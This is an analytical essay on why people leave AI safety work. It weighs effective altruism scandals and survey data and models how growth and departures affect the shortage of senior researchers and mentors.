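In October 2021 Zoe Curzi described lasting psychological harm from her time at Leverage Research, a Bay Area group that studied psychology and social change, where many members also lived together. Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, said he was sorry about her experience, and the organization opened an inquiry. Days later Jessica Taylor compared Curzi's account with her own time at MIRI and around the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Taylor experienced a psychotic episode in 2017 and thought that secrecy and fear about AI had contributed to it. Several colleagues disputed the comparison, and one prominent reply put more of the blame on a circle of people outside MIRI. Both women had left years before they published their accounts, so the publicity can't have caused their departures, although the experiences they described may have.

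The fraud at FTX affected far more people. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the public face of EA until FTX collapsed in November 2022. He denied intending to defraud anyone, but a jury convicted him. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, as AFP's *Effective Altruism* recounts.

In February 2023 TIME published several women's accounts of sexual harassment at parties, lunches and events connected to EA. One of the men described was a trustee of the charity that then housed CEA. He identified himself, apologized and resigned. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023) points out that such problems are harder to fix in a loose community without a clear hierarchy, where CEA has limited authority.

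That September a LessWrong post reported complaints from two former employees of Nonlinear, a small organization that supported AI safety projects. The two had lived and traveled with its founders, and said the founders had underpaid and isolated them. The founders denied the main allegations and later published a long rebuttal with messages and other documents.

*CEA's response to sexual harassment* (Fran, 2026) is the most detailed recent account. In 2024, a colleague at CEA wrote a document that included a sexualized description of Fran's rape, which had happened outside work. At least 11 employees eventually had access to it. After Fran complained the following year, an external review found that this was harassment. CEA still expected her to work in the same office as the colleague, so she resigned. A second review found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had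 not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The reviewer found no sign that managers had recognized the harassment and ignored it.

CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, apologized and said the organization had made "substantial mistakes". He said the colleague had submitted the document as part of a complaint about someone's behavior, and staff focused on the complaint rather than what the document said about Fran. The colleague no longer works at CEA. Fran's settlement had no confidentiality clause, which surprised her lawyer. This suggests that such clauses are common, so similar cases elsewhere may stay private.

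In September 2026 Manifund, a charity that funds AI safety and other projects, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister company Alameda Research and gone to prison for her part in the fraud. Manifund's chief executive, Austin Chen, presented the hire as good for the charity but admitted it "could blow up quite badly", according to Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*. Robinson believed in second chances but thought Ellison had not yet earned back the community's trust. CEA stopped giving Manifund a platform at its events. The hire is too recent for any survey to show whether people left EA over it.

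### What members told the surveys

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that runs the EA Survey, asked EA community members about FTX within weeks of its collapse. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who answered in December 2022. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) covers 398 people who answered a follow-up a year later.

| What a scandal can change | Finding | When |
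|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's public figures or leaders | December 2022 |
| Membership | 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public | December 2022 |
| | 31% had stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its ideas or projects | December 2023 to January 2024 |
| | 5.5% had stopped going to EA events | December 2023 to January 2024 |
| Work | 4.3% had stopped working on any EA projects | December 2023 to January 2024 |

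Far more people lost trust in EA or became quieter about it than stopped working on its projects. The first survey suggests that many kept working because they still accepted EA's principles, which were their original reason for doing the work. While 58% said FTX had given them concerns about EA's central organizations and 48% about the leaders of those organizations, only 25% had new concerns about EA's principles.

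Satisfaction with the effective altruism community fell modestly after FTX collapsed. People who answered in December 2022 rated the community about half a point lower, on a scale from 1 to 10, than they remembered rating it before the collapse. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, gives an average of 7.26 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who responded after the collapse. The average was 6.77 in the follow-up a year later. In the newest wave, which opened in December 2024 and drew 2,078 respondents, it was 7.11, not significantly different from 2020.

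The rise in satisfaction from 6.77 to 7.11 isn't clear evidence of a recovery, because the follow-up survey recruited respondents differently. Some of its respondents came from a forum post that also advertised a survey about harassment, and they were less satisfied than those who came from an email to earlier participants.

Of the 398 people in the follow-up, 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community. The most common "very important" reasons were how EA chooses its causes (22%), its leadership (20%), diversity and inclusion (19%), scandals (18%) and too much focus on AI and the long-term future (16%). FTX was a very important reason for 13%, while 4% named OpenAI, 3% harassment scandals and 1% Nonlinear. OpenAI's board, which included members with ties to EA, had briefly removed Sam Altman a few weeks before the follow-up.

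About nine people named harassment, and the percentage doesn't show how badly it affected them. Nearly every member had heard about FTX, whereas harassment may be decisive for one person and unknown to her colleagues. Respondents gave these as reasons for dissatisfaction. They didn't have to say why they had changed their behavior, and Moss and colleagues found no obvious link between particular complaints and particular changes.

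### Why the people who left are missing

A community survey tends to miss people who have left. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invites anyone who identifies with EA or engages with it at all. But someone who has deleted their forum account and muted the group chats probably won't see the invitation, and if they do, they may reasonably conclude that it isn't meant for them.

A community can appear to recover from a scandal in surveys because its unhappy members have left. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, and after a scandal 900 of them have an average satisfaction of 7.1 and the other 100 have an average of 3. The overall average is 6.7. If the unhappy 100 leave before the next survey, the average will rise to 7.1 even if none of the remaining members are more satisfied.

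Asking people whether they expect to stay has the same weakness. In 2022, 84.1% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in EA three years later, and in 2024 the figure was 85.9%. People who quit in 2023 could have lowered the 2022 figure, but they were no longer among the respondents in 2024.

One survey result suggests that many unhappy members stay. In the newest wave, people who joined before 2010 had an average satisfaction of 6.25, compared with 7.55 for those who joined in 2024. If unhappy members mostly left, the remaining veterans should be more satisfied than newcomers. But the veterans may have been harder to please from the start, so many unhappy members could still have left.

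### Did scandals drive people out of AI safety?

Scandals could have caused much attrition through disaffiliation only if they led many people to leave the community and leaving ended those people's work on AI safety.

The FTX scandal made many people less willing to associate with EA in public, and some of them presumably left. But people also leave EA over ordinary disagreements. For example, *Why I'm leaving* (June 2024) criticizes the movement for valuing community building, fundraising and speculative calculations above concrete projects.

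Some of these disagreements mainly push out people who don't work on AI. In 2026 one effective altruist who works on another cause wrote that people like them now got less professional and social benefit from the community than in 2022. Their values hadn't changed, but it had become hard to find others who could discuss their work. A survey would correctly record such a person as less engaged, but this wouldn't shrink the AI safety workforce.

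People who put more weight on long-term causes, including AI risk, were less worried about FTX and trusted EA's main organizations more. In the 2022 survey, they were also more likely to expect to stay (correlation 0.29). So people in AI safety probably leave the EA community at a lower rate than its members overall.

The second premise is weaker, because people who had stopped saying "EA" while still promoting its ideas were, if anything, somewhat less likely than others to report more drastic changes, such as stopping their projects or no longer attending events. Many were probably avoiding a damaged name. Some may not have disaffiliated at all, since a person can consider herself a member and still leave "EA" out of a grant application.

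Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known person to reject the effective altruism label. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now distances himself from it. He is an imperfect example of an AI safety worker because much of Anthropic's work is on capabilities, and AFP doesn't say he distanced himself because of a scandal. Still, he didn't have to change jobs to reject the label.

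Fran, by contrast, resigned from CEA but wrote that she still likes EA and is "still around". Her main responsibility was organizing the EA Global conferences, so her departure does not count as attrition from AI safety by the definition used here.

Public statements by people leaving AI companies don't support the claim either. None of the six accounts discussed earlier gives a scandal in EA as a reason for leaving. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports two more departures in September 2026, both from safety teams at Google DeepMind. Bilal Chughtai said he was extremely concerned about where AI development was heading, and Josh Engels moved to METR because he doubted that current systems were safe enough to improve themselves. However, people who leave over a scandal may prefer not to say so, especially if it harmed them.

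Field growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because headcounts leave out people who came and went, and the field might have grown faster without the scandals. McAleese's counts rose from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, a period that includes the aftermath of FTX, the TIME article and the dispute over Nonlinear. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that engagement with the organization's own programs fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025. AI safety therefore seems to have grown while EA mostly shrank, which suggests that the field could recruit without a growing community behind it.

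The survey allows a rough estimate of how many people could have left. If 4.3% of the 400 people then in AI safety had stopped working after FTX, that would be about 17 people. People who have stopped are less likely to answer, and if they were a third as likely as others, the true share would be about 12%, or 48 people. Both numbers probably overestimate the effect of scandals, because they assume nobody stopped for another reason. At the ordinary exit rate of 5% to 10% a year suggested earlier, 20 to 40 of the 400 would have left within a year anyway.

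Scandals are therefore a poor general explanation for attrition from AI safety. They explain a good deal of lost trust and some disaffiliation, and they may have led a few dozen people at most to stop working on AI safety in the year after FTX's collapse. The low number of departures doesn't lessen the harm to victims of misconduct.

### When leaving one means leaving the other

Leaving the community is most likely to end someone's work when her friends, housing, funding and job all come from it. A researcher at a government institute who loses faith in EA's leaders can stop going to EA events and keep her salary. Someone who has a grant from an EA funder, lives in a group house with colleagues and needs references from the same people may have to replace all four at once. If she had an 80% chance of replacing each in time, and the chances were independent, she would have a 41% chance of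 replacing them all.

The risks of losing friends and losing funding aren't independent, because the people involved know one another. If a researcher accuses a well-connected person of misconduct, she may lose a friend, and that friend may advise her next funder. She could keep quiet to protect her career or leave the field without explaining why, and a survey would not record either choice as a response to misconduct.

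The two employees at Nonlinear depended on their employers for their living arrangements. Even if the founders' account of the dispute is entirely right, an employee who lives and travels with her boss has to find another place to live before she can comfortably resign.

Fran's case shows that avoiding one person in a small organization can be impossible. CEA, which had about 50 employees, proposed a no-contact order between her and a colleague in the same office. By her account, staff suggested separate walking routes and mealtimes. The colleague could still attend the conferences she organized, so she couldn't avoid him without giving up the main part of her job.

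AI safety has some of the same overlap. Staff from many AI safety organizations share a building at Constellation's research center, so a researcher who changed employers to get away from someone might still meet him at lunch. To avoid him, she might have to move to another city or leave the field. An employer can offer a transfer or dismiss the person responsible, but no employer controls the building, the parties or the group houses.

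In the newest EA Survey, highly engaged members were more likely than less engaged members to say EA had worsened their mental health (18.3% vs. 8.9%), but also more likely to say EA had improved it (39.9% vs. 32.9%). Close ties to the community discourage people from leaving AI safety, but also make it harder for them to continue the work if they break with the community.

The connection should weaken as more people find jobs at universities, companies and government bodies that don't depend on EA money. Over half of the technical workforce in McAleese's 2025 count was at nonprofits and smaller companies, where that money probably matters most. Some of these people could also lose their work without disaffiliating or losing trust in anyone. According to Protos, Chen has wondered whether hiring Ellison could force Manifund to shut down. If it did, researchers who rely on its grants would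 need another funder.

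## How departures affect the shortage of senior researchers

A field can replace the people it loses only if someone trains newcomers. In AI safety, senior researchers do most of this training, because they need little guidance to set a research direction and supervise others. Many employers say they have too few senior researchers. Departures may contribute to the shortage, but the field nearly tripled in three years, so it would be short of experienced people even if nobody had left.

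### What employers say they lack

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025. He concluded that technical organizations have trouble taking on juniors because they have too few people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they are usually already senior. Some larger organizations could have supervised more people, but their internal rules limited new posts. Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose whom to interview.

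*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (MATS, 2024) used 31 interviews to test the common claim that the field was limited mainly by a lack of research leaders. It found this "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organizations, which began to need managers as they approached 20 staff. Smaller ones usually had plenty of ideas from their founders. Many interviewees asked for roughly 50 more people to run experiments, 10 to manage them and only one or two to invent new research agendas. In the discussion under the report, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that a lack of managers would probably limit the team's growth.

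BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly reports that hiring managers had the most trouble finding people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. Few candidates have five years of direct experience in AI safety, so employers also consider people with strong records in other fields.

The main counterevidence comes from 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which covers 38 leaders of AI safety organizations. The leaders had the most trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who knew the field. Senior researchers weren't on the list. But the leaders ran many kinds of organizations, and a good chief of staff can take over a lot of a senior researcher's management work.

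The sources that report a shortage are less independent than they seem. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, but mainly reports the views of MATS's Ryan Kidd. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, also finds that people who can mentor juniors are scarce, but warns that it relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. Still, MATS has little reason to exaggerate this particular shortage, because the shortage implies that many MATS graduates will struggle to find jobs.

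MATS itself doesn't seem short of mentors. Its summer 2025 program had 57 mentors for 98 fellows (1.7 fellows per mentor), and 115 people had applied to mentor. The summer 2026 program planned for 100 mentors and 120 fellows (1.2 per mentor). Mentors sometimes share projects, so each may work with more fellows than these ratios suggest. Less prestigious programs may find it harder to attract mentors, but the shortage probably affects jobs more than fellowships. A MATS mentor can spend as little as an hour a week per fellow for 10 to 12 weeks, whereas an employer may have to supervise a new hire for years.

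### What senior researchers do

Employers find research taste the hardest skill to teach. It is the ability to spot a promising direction, choose a project of the right size and decide what to do next. According to MATS, experienced experimenters can often predict how an experiment will turn out, and they know what to run as soon as computing power becomes free. A junior researcher without this judgment might spend three months on an experiment whose result wouldn't matter.

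Courses can teach programming and statistics, but people seem to learn research taste mostly by working with someone who has it. MATS's interviewees said that people who develop new research agendas need regular arguments with experienced colleagues as well as reading and experiments. Those colleagues have little time, and many work in places newcomers can't easily enter.

Senior researchers also help employers decide whom to hire. Employers give little weight to academic references because, as one of Teichman's interviewees put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They put more trust in an evaluation from a safety researcher whose standards they know. When such a researcher leaves the field, juniors lose a teacher and perhaps their most useful reference.

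Research managers can take over part of a senior researcher's job. MATS employs research managers who meet most fellows weekly, help them past obstacles and coordinate projects. According to 80,000 Hours, a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and former project managers and executive coaches can do the work well. This frees some of a senior researcher's time, but fellows still need senior researchers, because a coach who notices that a fellow is stuck may not recognize that the research question is a bad one.

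### How growth and departures dilute experience

A simple model can separate the effect of departures from the effect of growth. Suppose that becoming senior takes six years, that everyone enters with no experience, that the field grows by a factor *g* each year, and that a share *h* of its members leaves each year. Everyone who is now senior was in the field six years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of *g*<sup>6</sup>. A share (1 − *h*)<sup>6</sup> of the people in the field then remain, so senior people make up ((1 − *h*)/*g*)<sup>6</sup> of the field now.

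McAleese's counts of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply that *g* is about 1.4. A field of 1,000 people that had grown at this rate would have had 133 members six years earlier. If none of them had left, they would make up 13% of the field today. If 10% had left each year, 71 would remain, or 7%.

| Annual exit rate | Senior share if the field grows 20% a year | 30% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
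| None | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| 4.4% (Todd's estimate for the most engaged effective altruists) | 26% | 16% | 10% |
| 10% (upper end of the best guess for AI safety) | 18% | 11% | 7% |
| 15% (within the range of staff turnover at AI companies) | 13% | 8% | 5% |

McAleese fitted curves to his data and got slower growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. The curves probably understate growth, because his method overestimates the field's size in the early years. The two headcounts may overstate growth. The true rate could be anywhere between 20% and 40%.

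Fast growth explains most of the scarcity. If the field grows 40% a year and 10% of people leave each year, then over six years growth divides the senior share by 7.5 and exits divide it by another 1.9. However, growth lowers the share only by adding juniors, while departures reduce the number of seniors. Six years of 10% exits leave 47% fewer seniors than if nobody had left, however fast the field grows. The share matters most to a junior looking for a mentor, while the number matters more to a funder who wants someone to lead a new project.

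The shortage that growth creates also eases as newcomers gain experience. If the field stopped growing and only replaced the 10% of members who left each year, more than half of its members would have at least six years' experience after six years. Attrition would then be the main limit on the senior share.

Departures also make training harder because employers that want to keep growing have to hire more beginners to replace the people who leave. At 40% growth, the model gives about two first-year staff for each senior if nobody leaves, three at an exit rate of 4.4%, five at 10% and eight at 15%. This load could drive more people away. Seniors might tire of constantly supervising juniors, and job demands–resources theory predicts that juniors with little support are more likely to burn out. Nobody has measured either effect in AI safety.

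### What a hundred departures cost over five years

In the model, a field of 1,000 people with 40% growth and 10% exits has 734 members with less than three years' experience, 195 mid-career members with three to five years, and 71 seniors. Suppose each senior can train two newcomers a year.

If a senior researcher leaves today, the field loses about four years of senior work over the next five years, not the full five, because the person might have left later anyway. If a senior researcher trains two newcomers a year, about eight people miss out on training. Someone with four years' experience would have become senior in two years, so if they leave, the field loses about two years of senior work over the same period. If a first-year researcher leaves, the field loses their own work, but they wouldn't have become senior within five years.

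A hundred departures in one year can therefore do very different amounts of damage depending on who leaves.

| | Under three years' experience | Mid-career | Senior | Years of senior work lost over five years | Newcomers not trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits spread evenly | 73 | 20 | 7 | 78 | 156 |
| Exits mainly mid-career | 33 | 60 | 7 | 152 | 304 |

The loss of senior work nearly doubles between the two cases, even though the exit rate is 10% and the same number of seniors leave in both. Sixty departures would equal almost a third of the field's few mid-career people. A survey of current seniors would not show the damage for several years.

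No one knows whether mid-career people leave AI safety at an unusual rate. Family commitments may lead some of them to leave, as Todd suspected happens among effective altruists, while newcomers are more often on short contracts. Exit rates by experience level would show which matters more.

The last column of the table assumes that nobody else would train those newcomers, which is too pessimistic for fellowships. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS. If he had left the field before mentoring any of them, others would probably have mentored most of them, given that the 2025 program had twice as many prospective mentors as it used. The fellows might have learned less, but the field wouldn't have lost 60 people. A small organization with one expert in its specialty is more vulnerable, because nobody else there can take over.

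The table also doesn't account for newcomers who never get trained and so can't later train others. In this model, that loss appears only after the sixth year.

People can keep mentoring after they leave an organization. Abram Demski lost his job at MIRI in 2024 and was mentoring for MATS's summer 2026 program, with a weekly hour for each fellow and a two-hour group meeting. A senior researcher might also leave a research post to train more people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a staff member at Coefficient Giving, argues that many people now being hired by larger safety organizations would do more good by founding or joining groups that bring people into the field.

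Researchers can also stop mentoring without leaving the field. A researcher who becomes a grantmaker still works on AI safety but may no longer supervise anyone. A grantmaker quoted in the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* thought the loss from such moves was usually so large that it could outweigh the benefit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also suggests that when an organization can't find a new leader, a researcher may take over out of duty. Outsiders would see a filled post, but the organization would have lost some of its research capacity.

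### Experienced people from other fields

In the model, everyone enters with no experience, but in reality some people arrive after long careers elsewhere. At 40% growth and 10% exits, if one in 15 entrants could lead from the start, the senior share would rise from 7% to 13%, the same as if nobody had left.

Outsiders can fill some roles more easily than others. MATS found in 2024 that safety organizations often hire managers with little background in the field. People who run experiments may need six months or more of extra study. MATS considered it nearly impossible to hire outsiders who could set new research agendas, because the best preparation is to spend a long time thinking about AI safety. Outside recruitment could therefore ease the shortage of managers much more than the shortage of people with good research ideas.

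In 2026 two writers on AI safety hiring interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, along with seven leaders and recruiters already in it. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and government. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. For seven of the 18, continuing to try no longer felt sustainable. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health said that several people in AI safety considered former government employees too rigid for the work.

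Employers gave a more mixed account. One said at least 20 applicants in each hiring round looked ready to move forward. Another found people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. The interviews can't show how many of the 18 could have led a safety team. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented.

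People who give up before they get a job don't count as attrition. But a capable manager who gives up after eight months of applications leaves the field as short of managers as one who is hired and then quits. Faster hiring could therefore relieve the shortage even if the exit rate stayed the same.

Hiring for experience alone is also risky. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers filling senior operations posts often have to choose between juniors who care about AI risk and experienced people who don't. An experienced hire who doesn't care about AI risk might manage a research team well but leave for a better offer, or steer the team toward work that has little to do with severe risks. A trial period on a real project would reveal more about this than asking candidates which conferences they have attended.

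### Other ways the model could be wrong

The six-year threshold is arbitrary. A contributor to MATS's 2024 report wrote that many organizations promote managers from within, especially if they have plenty of associates with more than a year at the organization and the right people skills. If four years were enough, seniors would make up 26% of the field if nobody left and 17% if 10% left each year, again assuming 40% growth. Attrition would also do less harm, since people would have fewer years to leave before becoming senior.

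Some people will never lead a team, however long they stay. If only one in three people with six years' experience can set a direction and supervise others, the 7% in the model falls to just over 2%. Several of MATS's interviewees also thought that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise, so the same person may not be able to both set a direction and supervise.

People who return ease the shortage only a little. If a fifth of leavers soon came back, an exit rate of 10% would effectively be 8%, and the senior share would rise only from 7% to 8%. Leavers who keep advising from outside, as Irving does for AISI, still contribute some of what they know, but they usually can't supervise a junior from day to day.

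AI systems could change the result far more. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do. Experienced engineers notice when a model has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it and someone else has to rewrite it. The organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

Existing seniors would have more time if they had fewer juniors to supervise. But juniors develop research taste partly by running experiments, and if AI systems run the experiments instead, fewer juniors may become senior, which would make each senior who leaves harder to replace. The shortage could instead disappear if AI systems became good at choosing research directions. Forecasts of hiring needs are uncertain. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need, and when a reader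 asked how well that report had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked.

### Keeping one senior or recruiting several juniors

A contributor to MATS's 2024 report estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more hires and is responsible for about half of what the team produces, which makes the manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. Keeping the manager is worth less if the organization could have hired those people anyway.

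Replacing a senior researcher takes several recruits. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. If 75 of every 100 fellows entered the field and 10% of them left each year, about 40 would remain after six years, or one for every 2.5 fellows. If only one in three of those who remained could lead, producing one leader would take about 7.5 fellows. MATS lists a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing power for each fellow, so 7.5 fellows would cost about $325,000 before housing, meals and staff. At an hour a week per fellow for 12 weeks, they would also take up 90 hours of mentors' time.

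Keeping a senior researcher could be cheaper. Suppose an employer spent $10,000 a year on each senior, for example on extra leave or an assistant, and this cut their exit rate from 10% to 5%. The employer would have to spend this on 20 seniors to prevent one departure, at a total cost of $200,000. If the rate fell only to 9%, preventing one departure would take 100 seniors and $1 million. On these figures, the spending costs less than fellowships only if it lowers the exit rate by at least three percentage points.

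This comparison slightly understates the value of fellowships, because fellows do useful research long before they become senior, and those who never lead can still contribute. It also understates the value of retention, because a senior researcher who stays can supervise people now, while someone who starts in 2026 won't have six years' experience until 2032. If powerful AI arrives before then, a new recruit may never fill the gap.

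Retention spending would be more effective if employers and funders could direct it at people likely to leave. A senior researcher whose grant is about to end is easy to identify, and a few months of pay might keep her. Extra pay is less likely to keep someone who has lost faith in the research.

Potential managers may lack status rather than money. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who start and run organizations, and that this pushes talented founders and managers out. Its author, a founder, acknowledges the conflict of interest and admits that many of the claims have little evidence behind them. If the argument is right, the field is losing some of the people who could make room for its juniors, and giving founders and managers more recognition would cost very little.

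An organization with more juniors than it can supervise would probably gain more from keeping a senior researcher than from hiring another junior, who would only add to the supervision load. A program like MATS, which has more prospective mentors than it uses, can still gain by recruiting more fellows, provided that someone will be able to supervise them after they graduate.
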